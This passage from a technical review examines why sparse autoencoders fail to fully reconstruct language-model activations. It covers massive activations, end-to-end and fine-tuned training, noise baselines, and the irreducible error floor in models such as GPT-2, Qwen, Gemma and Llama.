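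Delisle and Tan counted the tilted features in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features pointed at least slightly along PC1, which left the autoencoder very little capacity to represent anything else the model had computed about those tokens.

### Carrying PC1 around the autoencoder

Delisle and Tan's remedy, the bypass, never asks the autoencoder to rebuild PC1. Let μ be the average activation and v a vector of length 1 along PC1. The bypass measures how far the activation lies along PC1, subtracts that part before encoding, and restores it after decoding:

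c = v · (h − μ)

z = E(h − μ − cv)

ĥ = μ + D(z) + cv

The autoencoder trains only on what remains after the subtraction. This is like adding back the error term, but only in one direction, and it has a similar drawback: a researcher cannot change the information in c by editing features. There seems to be little of that information, since linear classifiers for sentiment, topic and emotion were about as accurate on activations with PC1 removed as on the full activations.

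Delisle and Tan used Wikipedia text to measure how much worse nine models performed when reconstructions replaced the activations at each model's middle layer. The autoencoders were small, with only four times as many features as the activation has coordinates.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Splice cost (nats) | Rise in perplexity | Cost with bypass (nats) | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
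| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.115 | 12.2% | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.238 | 26.9% | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.108 | 11.4% | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.081 | 8.4% | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.159 | 17.3% | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.089 | 9.3% | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.089 | 9.3% | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.080 | 8.4% | 0.078 | 2.8% |
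| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.176 | 19.2% | 0.175 | 0.6% |

Except in Qwen, roughly 90% or more of the harm from reconstruction remains, so massive activations account for only a small part of it.

### Why the benefit varies so much

PC1's share of the variance explains some of the difference in gains between models. The share is highest in Qwen, and the three models where it is below 90% all gain less than 5%. But Llama-3.1-8B has about the same share as GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B and gains only 3.2%.

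A better explanation may be whether a token's position predicts its PC1 coordinate. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's coordinate with the average for its position in the text. This added 1.86 nats to the loss in Qwen, between 0.08 and 0.30 in the three larger Pythia models, and less than 0.005 in Llama, GPT-2 and both Gemma models. They did not run this test on Pythia-70M. Apart from GPT-2, the models benefit from the bypass in almost exactly the same order. Llama's massive activations occur mainly at the marker that opens every text, where the activation is always the same, so the autoencoder has only one large vector to learn. Leaving out the first position reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama, but in Qwen it stays at 99.7%.

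Even at ordinary tokens, about 27 of the 64 active features in Qwen's autoencoder pointed partly along PC1, compared with about three for GPT-2 and one for Pythia-1.4B. With the bypass, the squared error outside PC1 fell by 15% at Qwen's ordinary tokens and by 88% at tokens with massive activations.

Pythia-1.4B benefited in a different way. Its error outside PC1 fell by only 1.6% overall, but splicing in the reconstructions degraded its predictions 10% less. The error hardly changed at most tokens but fell by 61% at the 3% with massive activations. Later layers attend heavily to these tokens, which would explain why errors there do so much harm.

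GPT-2's gain may not be real. The table relies on one trained autoencoder per condition. In a separate comparison that averaged three training runs, GPT-2's loss with reconstructions was 4.114 nats both with and without the bypass. In the same comparison, the bypass lowered Qwen's loss by 0.043 nats, or by 0.039 nats when the version with the bypass used 63 features instead of 64 to offset the extra number it carries.

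A seemingly simpler remedy is to leave tokens with massive activations out of the training data, but the resulting autoencoder reconstructs those tokens very badly. When Delisle and Tan tried this on Qwen, the model's loss with reconstructed activations rose from 2.50 to 2.87 nats. The training data for Qwen Scope, a suite of autoencoders from 2026, is filtered in a similar way. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, one of its autoencoders leaves 24% of the variance unexplained if the test also excludes extreme activations, and 102% if it includes them, which is worse than replacing every activation with the average. When splicing in such an autoencoder, it is probably better to keep the original activations at the extreme tokens.

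Delisle and Tan also tried whitening, which rescales activations so that most directions vary about equally during training. It reduced Qwen's loss almost as much as the bypass did, even though it made the FVU, the usual measure of reconstruction error, 2.4 times as high.

### Training on the model's output

If distance is such a poor guide, an obvious alternative is to train the autoencoder on the model's behavior, as Cunningham and colleagues had suggested. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this by splicing the autoencoder into the model throughout training. They kept the model's own weights fixed and trained the autoencoder to minimize

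KL(spliced output, original output) + λ Σ|zᵢ|

Training then does not reward the autoencoder for reproducing parts of the activation that don't affect the prediction. At layer 6 of GPT-2, with the same number of active features, splicing in its reconstructions increased the model's loss by less than 45% as much as splicing in an ordinary autoencoder's. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary autoencoder more features or more data did not noticeably reduce the difference in loss.

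The objection is that the spliced model might reach the right output in a different way from the original. In the three-number example, where h = (3.4, 4, 1), suppose the output is the sum of the second and third coordinates, which is 5. An autoencoder that can't write to the third coordinate could match this output with the reconstruction (3, 5, 0), so the splice cost would be zero. Removing the second feature would then reduce the output to 0, which suggests that this feature was responsible for all of it. Removing the second coordinate from the original activation would only have reduced the output to 1.

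Keeping the error term does not help here, because the edit still uses the same mistaken feature size. It subtracts 5 from the second coordinate, which takes it from 4 to −1, and the output is again −1 + 1 = 0.

Braun and colleagues found signs that something like this happens. The autoencoder trained only on outputs had a similar splice cost to an ordinary one, but it left activations at every later layer much further from the originals. They therefore trained a third version, which also penalizes squared error at all later layers. In the example, this penalty would discourage the false solution as long as later layers still represent the two coordinates separately. The table compares three autoencoders with roughly similar splice costs.

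| Trained to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and all later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Matching the later layers as well kept most of the advantage and reduced the errors in the last layers to about the level of the ordinary autoencoder. This makes it less likely that the model reaches its output through a completely different computation. But the test used unedited reconstructions, and two activations that produce nearly the same results can produce different ones when a researcher changes a feature.

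### Cheaper ways to get the same gain

Later work suggests that autoencoders can get most of the benefit of end-to-end training without using it from the start. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders on reconstruction error, then added a KL divergence term for the last 25 million tokens, rescaling it at each step so that the two terms had equal weight. This reduced the added loss from splicing in the reconstructions by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, the method took about half as long as full end-to-end training and matched or beat it with 40 or more active features, but did worse with 20.

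Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the autoencoder fixed and adjusted the language model to work with it. They used LoRA, a standard method that adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix, and trained the corrections to bring the spliced model's output closer to the original's. The average increase in loss caused by splicing in the autoencoder fell by 30% to 55%, but the corrections raised the loss on 37% of tokens. Correcting only the layer after the autoencoder achieved 88% of the reduction from correcting all later layers.

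Karvonen found that after fine-tuning the autoencoder, adapting the model or adding a small correction after the autoencoder, applying the other two methods achieves little more. Even a correction to the autoencoder that could act along only two directions captured more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. Karvonen infers that ordinary training leaves a common error that is easy to fix. Massive activations are one speculative explanation, since they also affect very few directions.

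Adapting the model has a disadvantage for editing because the researcher is no longer studying the original network. Chen and colleagues respond that adaptation brings activations in the layers after the splice slightly closer to the original model's. This offers some reassurance about the unedited case, but the adapted layers could still respond differently to an edit than the original layers would.

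### Benchmarks and several layers at once

A small rise in loss can be hard to relate to anything a user would notice. Chen and colleagues therefore tested Gemma 2 models with an autoencoder in place on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Both have four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Test | Original model | With autoencoder | With autoencoder, model adapted |
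|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MMLU | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HellaSwag | 55.0% | 50.9% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | HellaSwag | 61.2% | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | MMLU | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | HellaSwag | 65.3% | 61.0% | 62.7% |

On MMLU, the smallest model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing, and the largest lost under 3%. Losses on HellaSwag showed no such trend with size. Unlike OpenVLA, the models in these tests did not have to build on a long series of their own outputs.

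Replacing activations at several layers does far more damage than replacing them at one. Chen and colleagues inserted autoencoders from Llama Scope, an open suite, into Llama-3.1-8B. The model's total loss was 3.55 nats with three autoencoders (a perplexity of about 35) and 7.83 nats with seven (about 2,500). Five autoencoders at a different set of layers gave a loss of almost 10 nats, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency alone. The damage depends on which layers have autoencoders as well as how many. Each later autoencoder receives activations that earlier reconstructions have already distorted, which differ from the ones it was trained on. Errors compound in a similar way with transcoders.

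Adapting the model greatly reduced the loss, to 2.45 nats with three autoencoders and 2.78 with seven, or perplexities of about 12 and 16. So the reconstructions still contained much of the information needed for prediction, but in a form that the original layers couldn't use.

The harm also depends on where a single autoencoder is placed. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that reconstructing the outputs of attention layers generally did more harm than reconstructing the residual stream or the outputs of feed-forward layers. For the latter two sites, the harm was small in the first two layers, markedly larger in layers 2 to 4 (counting from zero), and gradually smaller after that.

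Newer autoencoders still leave out a substantial part of the activation. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of autoencoders and transcoders for its Gemma models. Delisle and Tan tested 12 of its autoencoders on Gemma-3-1B and found that they left between 5% and 26% of the total variance unexplained, and between 11% and 36% of the variance outside PC1. They did not report how much the model's predictions worsened when these autoencoders' reconstructions replaced its activations.

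### Whether a cheaper splice gives a better edit

Autoencoders that degrade the model less when spliced in have not reliably produced better edits. Karvonen tested the fine-tuned autoencoders on SAEBench, which includes two kinds of editing task. For ReLU autoencoders, fine-tuning improved scores on a test of changing one fact about an entity while preserving others, such as changing a city's country but not its language. But scores fell on a test that removes features to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading correlation.

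Delisle and Tan's editing experiment separates the effect of better reconstruction from the effect of choosing better features. They gave a model a sentence and tried to switch its preferred verb between "is" and "are" by copying five feature values from a sentence whose subject differed in grammatical number. An edit counted as successful only if copying from a control sentence, in which a noun other than the subject had changed, did not switch the preference. When they chose the five features from the 50 whose removal did the most damage, the edit never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen.

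They then tried two changes. First, they trained new autoencoders with the bypass. Second, they kept the old autoencoder, with its splice cost unchanged, and excluded from the ranking any features that point partly along PC1. The table gives success rates for both changes, with error-keeping edits and with replacement edits.

| Model | Old autoencoder, error kept | Old autoencoder, replacement | Bypass, error kept | Bypass, replacement |
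|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9.0% | 34.3% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 31.9% | 67.0% | 37.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.2% | 17.4% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 77.1% | 64.1% | 75.1% |

In Qwen, the bypass reduced the degradation from splicing in reconstructions by 44%, but edits with the old autoencoder succeeded about twice as often. Choosing suitable features clearly mattered, but there is no sign that reducing the degradation helped further.

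More surprisingly, replacement edits succeeded more often than error-keeping edits in every row. The design may explain part of the difference, because the two experiments used different sentences and different rules for picking the five features. The error term may also contain information about the original subject. An error-keeping edit would restore that information, and the new feature values would then have to outweigh it. Doubling the strength of the error-keeping edits with the old autoencoder raised their success rate to 49% in GPT-2 and 47% in Qwen, which fits this explanation. But a spliced model may also favor its original answer less strongly, which would make it easier for a replacement edit to change the verb even if the error term held no information about the subject.

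## Comparing autoencoder errors with random errors of the same size

Replacing a language model's activations with reconstructions makes the model perform worse, but perhaps any change of the same size would do as much harm. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small by comparing each reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a random point at the same distance from the original activation.

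### Same distance, more damage

Gurnee used public SAEs for the residual stream, with 32 features per coordinate of the activation, or 24,576 in all. Working on one layer at a time, Gurnee replaced the activation at every token in 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, about 2 million tokens altogether, and measured the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its new ones. One run used the reconstruction D(z). The other used

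h + ‖e‖ · u

where u is a vector of length 1 in a random direction, with every direction equally likely. Noise of this kind is isotropic.

Both replacements have the same squared error and therefore the same FVU. Yet the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random replacements did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee found this unsurprising, because replacing one layer's output disturbs a model much less than replacing the sum of all the earlier layers' outputs.

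Shrinkage makes reconstructions too short, but their overall length isn't the problem. When Gurnee kept the original activation's direction and gave it the reconstruction's length, the KL divergence was almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction to the correct length made the predictions slightly worse. Gurnee concluded that shrinkage wasn't the problem either, but the test doesn't fully support this, because shrinkage can also change an activation's direction. An encoder that subtracts 0.4 from every active feature removes 10% of a feature with strength 4 and 80% of one with strength 0.5, and no single scale factor can undo that.

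The gap could also have come from errors building up across tokens. An SAE may make similar mistakes at many tokens, and these could reinforce one another, whereas the random errors were unrelated. Gurnee therefore replaced the activation at a single token and measured the predictions there and at the tokens that followed. Both replacements did less damage than before, but the reconstruction still did more than twice as much as the random point at that token and at the next one, except at the next token when the replacement was in the last layer. Because this gap appears when only one token is replaced, accumulation across tokens can't explain it.

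Gurnee also compared individual reconstructions at layer 6 with 500 random points each. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random point, but many others did far more. The whole distribution of KL divergences was higher for reconstructions, so the average gap does not come from a few extreme tokens. Tokens with a large gap at one layer also tended to have one at other layers, so SAEs seem to have trouble with particular tokens. A token's rarity did not predict the size of its gap.

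### Missing features, error correction or a weak baseline

An SAE may leave out features that the model uses. GPT-2 small stores a token's position in about 20 dimensions, so an SAE might need about 20 active features to record position alone. Because SAEs are trained to use few features at once, an SAE may drop some of this information. Isotropic noise distorts every feature slightly, which could do less harm than losing a few completely.

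An explanation more favorable to SAEs is that their errors may do more damage than random noise because SAEs have found the model's real features. If feature directions overlap, as in superposition, every active feature slightly activates others. The model must filter out this interference somehow, perhaps by treating a feature as absent below some threshold, and the same mechanism would suppress isotropic noise. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 coordinates, so a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 along any given direction. An isotropic error of length 10 therefore shifts a typical feature by about 0.36, but an error of length 10 along one feature shifts that feature by 10. If an SAE has learned the right directions and only gets the strengths slightly wrong, its errors will lie along those directions, where the model is most sensitive.

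The size of the gap isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, because dropping a real feature also produces an error along that feature's direction. The comparison with 500 random points gives some evidence against the explanation more favorable to autoencoders. Gurnee pointed out that, under that explanation, nearly every reconstruction should do much more damage than the random points, but many did not.

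Isotropic noise may also be an unfair baseline. Gurnee suggested imagining a model with 1,000-dimensional activations that uses only 500 of the dimensions. Half of the noise's squared length would fall in the unused dimensions, while an SAE trained on real activations would make its errors mostly in the used ones. For small errors, KL divergence grows in proportion to squared length, so the noise would increase it about half as much as the SAE's errors would. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 2.2 would require the model to use about 45% of the dimensions, and a ratio of 4.5 would require about 22%. Those shares seem plausible, so the ratios alone don't show that the SAE's errors are unusual.

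### Using real activations as the baseline

The results in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) are relevant to both error correction and the choice of baseline, although the study did not include SAE errors. When Heimersheim and Mendel moved GPT-2's activations in various directions, the predictions hardly changed at first, then changed quickly. This plateau lasted until about 40 degrees when they rotated an activation without changing its length. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau. A model that corrects small errors would behave this way, but they acknowledged that GPT-2 might just behave oddly on unfamiliar activations.

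They also found that isotropic directions affected the predictions much less than random directions based on the activations' covariance, which describes how much the activations vary along each direction. But they constructed the covariance-based directions by moving from the original activation toward another one, which adds the new activation and removes part of the original.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that taking away the original increases the effect. They proposed using the difference between two unrelated activations instead:

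d = x₁ − x₂

x₁ and x₂ came from real text in one version and from a normal distribution with the same covariance in the other. If activations are sums of features plus a constant, subtracting one activation from the other cancels the constant, so d is a combination of features.

A repeat of Gurnee's experiment also found a gap between reconstructions and isotropic noise. The gap mostly disappeared when reconstructions were compared with covariance-matched differences of the same length as the SAE's error. At layer 6, the two had nearly the same average KL divergence for each of several SAEs. The match was less consistent at other layers. An earlier write-up by Lee (2024) reports that reconstructions did more damage than the covariance-matched baseline at some layers and less at others. This variation remains unexplained.

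The two versions of the baseline gave similar results, even though normally distributed activations lack the few active features that each real activation is supposed to have. This suggests that the overall shape of the activations explains most of Gurnee's gap, without any special sensitivity to individual features. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that SAE errors are no longer "pathologically large" by this standard. However, the errors do as much damage as before. The baseline adds features from one unrelated text and subtracts features from another, so an error can do a lot of harm without doing more than the baseline does.

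The new baseline may also be flawed, because SAE errors can be spread across directions differently from the activations. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, less than 0.3% of the squared error lay along PC1, even though PC1 accounts for most of the activations' variance. A covariance-matched direction could lie mostly along PC1 if the covariance includes the tokens with massive activations. The baseline could then be too harsh or too lenient, depending on how sensitive the model is to PC1 at ordinary tokens. Random vectors with the covariance of the SAE's own errors would be a better match. Any remaining gap would have to come from something about individual errors other than the directions they usually take.

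### Errors that do less damage than noise

With SAEs trained on the model's output, a large error can also be fairly harmless. Lee and Heimersheim lengthened each error vector from Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs to see when the predictions would change. The KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, two unrelated activations at that layer were about 82 apart on average.

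Lee's write-up suggests that these SAEs' errors may lie in parts of activation space that the model rarely uses. An unedited reconstruction would then look good, but it might not stay harmless after an edit moved it further.

Some evidence also suggests that ordinary SAE reconstructions behave much like real activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), moving an activation toward one from another text had almost the same effect as moving it toward an SAE's reconstruction of that other activation. The model's response changed suddenly in both cases, but slightly later for reconstructions. This suggests that reconstructions lie near real activations, but it is a weak test of the error itself, because the move between texts is usually much larger than the error.

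### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Gurnee's comparison on the large SAE suites of 2025 and 2026. Recent experiments have instead tested whether newer models are especially sensitive to feature directions, as the explanation more favorable to SAEs requires.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures how far an activation has to move along one direction, or along a mixture of two, before the model's response reaches a set level. If a and b are the distances along the two directions, each divided by the distance needed along that direction alone, the mixture reaches the same level when

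aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

When p = 2, an even mixture of the two directions needs the same total length as either direction alone. When p is larger, the mixture has to be longer, so the model reacts more strongly to a single direction than to a mixture of the same length.

In Gemma-2-9B, the average p was 2.28 for an SAE's most active features and 2.03 to 2.05 for principal components and two kinds of random direction. It was 2.42 for contrastive directions, which are differences between average activations for prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The SAE result supports special sensitivity, but the effect is small. At p = 2.28, an even mixture of two features has to be only about 4% longer than a single feature to affect the model equally. If the formula also held for 100 features, an error spread evenly over them would have to be about a third longer, but the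 experiment tested only pairs.

This also doesn't establish that SAE features are the directions the model is most sensitive to. In preliminary tests earlier in 2026 on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, moving along SAE features usually had about as much effect as moving along differences between random activations. Contrastive directions produced a response at much smaller distances. These results are compatible with Gurnee's, because a direction can have more effect than mixtures that include it but no more than a typical difference between activations. Together, the results make it hard to treat the gap Gurnee found as evidence that SAE features are the model's true features.

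### What equal distance says about an edit

For small errors, there is a formula that connects distance to harm. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses

KL ≈ ½ eᵀGe

where the matrix G describes how strongly the model's predictions react to a small change in each direction. In tests on 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the measured KL divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the predicted value, with a median of 1.000.

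Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. An error of length 0.1 then produces a KL divergence of 0.05 along the first and 0.0005 along the second. Isotropic noise of the same length gives the average over all directions, which here is about 0.025. The KL divergence from a small error is at most ½‖e‖² times the highest sensitivity, and how far it falls below that limit depends on the error's direction. Standard SAE training ignores G, as *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out, so it does not specifically push errors toward harmless directions.

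The direction of the error also determines which information survives. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) constructs two reconstructions with the same squared error and the same number of active features. Each preserves a different coordinate, so a newly fitted linear predictor can recover one quantity from the first reconstruction, and another from the second, as well as it could from the original. Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 small to preserve what such predictors can recover. This reduced the distortion in their predictions by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing the squared error. But on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, GPT-2 did worse with these SAEs spliced in than with ordinary ones. Unlike the newly fitted predictors, its later layers could not adapt to the reconstructions.

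Size is still a useful guide when comparing edits. Picozzi made 303 edits to Pythia-410M, each setting a single SAE feature to zero. The rank correlation between how strongly the feature had been active and the resulting KL divergence was 0.896. Accounting for the model's sensitivity raised it to 0.997.

In a replacement edit, the harm from the error also depends on the edit. Write Δ = W(z′ − z) for the intended change. The replacement edit moves the activation by Δ − e, so the formula gives

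KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀGΔ − ΔᵀGe + ½ eᵀGe

An edit that keeps the error has only the first term, and an unedited reconstruction has only the last. The middle term appears only when a researcher edits features and drops the error, and it can be positive or negative. In the three-number example, Δ = (0, −3.6, 0) and e = (0.4, 0.4, 1). If the model were equally sensitive in every direction, the three terms would be 6.48, 1.44 and 0.66 in arbitrary units. The middle term would then be more than twice the change measured in the unedited control. But some of this extra change is desirable, because it comes from removing the 0.4 of the target that an error-keeping edit leaves behind.

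The error-keeping edit can still do harm through Δ, and researchers often check for this by comparing it with a random change of the same length. Isotropic noise is too weak a control, because an edit could do several times more damage than the noise merely by moving the activation in directions that real activations use. The difference between two unrelated activations, scaled to the length of Δ, is a more demanding control.

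## What autoencoders leave out in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

The trends measured so far suggest that training larger autoencoders won't by itself eliminate reconstruction error. In GPT-4 and Google's Gemma 2 models, the error seems to level off well above zero as autoencoders grow, and some of the remaining error contains concepts that a researcher might want to edit.

### The floor

When Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4, a plain power law, in which every doubling of the number of features n cuts the error by the same percentage, did not describe the results well. The fit improved substantially when they added a constant:

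error = A · n^(−b) + c

The constant c is a floor on the FVU because it stays the same however large n becomes. In the fitted formula, c is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k), where k is the number of features active at each token. This gives a floor of about 20% for k = 32 and 18% for k = 128. With k = 128, the total FVU is 34% for 131,000 features and 23% for 17 million, so making the autoencoder 128 times larger removes about two thirds of the error above the floor. Doubling k lowers the floor by only about 6%.

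Gao and colleagues were unsure whether reconstruction error should have a floor. They suggested that activations might contain structure other than sparse features. In the extreme case, this would be unstructured noise, which is much harder for an autoencoder to model.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error term in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 329 public autoencoders for Gemma 2 (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 to fit their predictions and the rest to test them.

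They looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error term from the activation:

B = the matrix that minimizes E‖Bh − e‖²

This splits the error term into two parts:

linear error = Bh

nonlinear error = e − Bh

The fit also includes a constant, omitted here. The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction plus Bh leaves unexplained.

In the three-number example, the autoencoder ignores the third coordinate, so the error there equals the coordinate itself and a linear map predicts it perfectly. A linear map only partly predicts the error from shrinkage. Values of 0, 2 and 4 in the second coordinate give errors of 0, 0.4 and 0.4, because the encoder subtracts 0.4 from 2 and 4 but leaves 0 unchanged. The best-fitting straight line through these three points explains 75% of the variation in the error, so most of the shrinkage would count as linear error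 and the rest as nonlinear.

On the real models, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error term, depending on the autoencoder. The share was lower for larger autoencoders and for those with more active features. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed at about 12.2% for autoencoders of very different sizes with about 60 active features. In the version of the paper that Engels and colleagues published in 2025, the total FVU for n features follows the curve

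FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

The table shows what these two fits imply.

| Part of the variance | 16,000 features | 1 million features | Unlimited features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear error that disappears with size | 12.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Linear error that remains | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Nonlinear error | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Total unexplained | 31.1% | 21.9% | 18.6% |

The last column is extrapolated from seven autoencoder sizes, the largest with 64 times as many features as the smallest. At layers further from the middle of the models, the nonlinear part did shrink somewhat as the autoencoders grew, so the floor may be less fixed there.

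The size of the error was even easier to predict than its direction. A linear function of the activation explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in ‖e‖², although it did worse in the first and last few layers. This is surprising because squared length is not linear, but it would make sense if the error consisted largely of missing features that are nearly perpendicular. Suppose two perpendicular missing features have directions y₁ and y₂, and strengths of 3 and 4 whenever they are present. The squared length of the error is 9, 16 or 25, depending on which of them occur. The dot product of the activation with 3y₁ + 4y₂ gives the same numbers.

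Larger autoencoders also have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues could predict the larger autoencoder's squared error at each token quite accurately by multiplying the smaller one's by a fixed number. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as the autoencoders grew, while the nonlinear error at each token stayed mostly constant.

The linear map does more than correct for shrinkage. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations, but if the map only corrected for that, Bh would point in nearly the same direction as h, and their cosine similarity was only about 0.5. Missing features alone could explain the shorter length, since a reconstruction that captures 80% of an activation's squared length perfectly and misses the rest has √0.8 ≈ 89% of its length.

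### What the two parts contain

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

e = missing features + mistakes about learned features + dense remainder

The researchers suggest that the linear error consists mostly of features the autoencoder hasn't learned and a dense remainder, which is whatever part of an activation, such as noise, isn't a sum of a few features. They suggest that the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes about features the autoencoder has learned.

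If they are right, missing features are concepts that an editor can't select, while mistakes about learned features leave behind part of a concept that the editor did select, like the 0.4 that remains in the three-number example.

They tested the idea on artificial activations built from an autoencoder's own features, so they knew the right answer. Adding noise to these activations raised their estimate of the dense remainder (a correlation of 0.98), and adding noise to the reconstructions raised their estimate of the autoencoder's mistakes (0.90). But the method did not work as expected on sums of random vectors, so the interpretation depends on real features resembling the learned ones.

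Comparisons on real activations suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ, but not by much. Engels and colleagues took an autoencoder with 16,000 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and trained a new autoencoder on each part of its error. The new autoencoders left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error. A language model then wrote a description of each new feature and used it to predict where the feature would be active. Its predictions were about 5 percentage points better for features from the linear error.

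The third comparison involved splicing in the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part reduced the degradation from splicing roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps helped slightly more than its size would suggest. Leaving out the nonlinear error therefore harms the model's performance.

I would expect a larger gap between the new autoencoders if the nonlinear error contained no features. But errors in reconstructing learned features would lie along those features' directions, so an autoencoder trained on these errors might find interpretable features without finding any new concepts.

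Results on medical text give some independent support for treating linear error as missing features. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 on medical questions and answers alone. On such text, these explained 15% to 20% more variance than general-purpose autoencoders, and a linear map predicted less of the remaining error. Both results would be expected if the narrower training had turned missing medical concepts into features.

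There is also evidence for structure that isn't sparse. Autoencoders often learn dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed these features' directions from the activations and trained new autoencoders on what remained. The new autoencoders learned far fewer dense features, so the directions seem to belong to the model's activations rather than being an artifact of training. But autoencoders do learn at least some of these directions, so the result doesn't show that dense structure causes the floor.

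### Attempts to shrink the nonlinear error

If the nonlinear error came mainly from the encoder choosing the wrong features or strengths, a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which selects the same number of features step by step for each activation and adjusts their strengths to reduce the remaining error. The total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear FVU hardly changed. The encoder's choices are therefore probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error, although the decoder's directions could still be wrong.

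They also tried to predict the error from the three components that sum to the layer 20 activation: the previous layer's activation and the outputs of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Autoencoder reconstructions of these components each predicted 4% to 14% of the variance in the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% in the whole error term. The reconstruction at layer 20 itself predicted 50% of the variance in the nonlinear error, partly because the nonlinear error, h − D(z) − Bh, includes that reconstruction.

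Engels and colleagues suggest giving future autoencoders a separate channel for a few dense directions. Delisle and Tan's bypass essentially does this for PC1.

### Training a second autoencoder on the error

For missing features, a more direct remedy is to train another autoencoder to find them. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, did this for chemistry, Russian text and United Nations debates. The second autoencoder receives the same activation h as the first, but learns to output the first one's error:

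e ≈ W₂z₂, where z₂ = E₂(h)

The combined reconstruction is D(z) + W₂z₂. The second decoder has no constant offset, so it adds nothing when none of its features are active. It has only 1,024 features, and about five are active on an average token. The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at layer 24, with each model's total loss when it runs on the reconstructions.

| Text | Model | FVU, one autoencoder | FVU, two autoencoders | Loss, one (nats) | Loss, two (nats) |
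|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen | 42.9% | 28.4% | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Chemistry | Llama | 44.9% | 29.8% | 1.208 | 0.995 |
| Russian | Qwen | 54.5% | 27.5% | 4.716 | 2.060 |
| Russian | Llama | 34.3% | 28.7% | 2.538 | 2.411 |
| UN debates | Qwen | 30.7% | 22.6% | 2.464 | 2.279 |
| UN debates | Llama | 33.2% | 24.4% | 2.350 | 2.240 |

The largest gain was for Russian text in Qwen, whose first autoencoder was trained on educational web pages, mostly in English. Even there, more than a quarter of the variance remained unexplained. Allowing the second autoencoder 50 active features instead of five reduced Qwen's FVU on the UN debates only from 22.6% to 20.2%.

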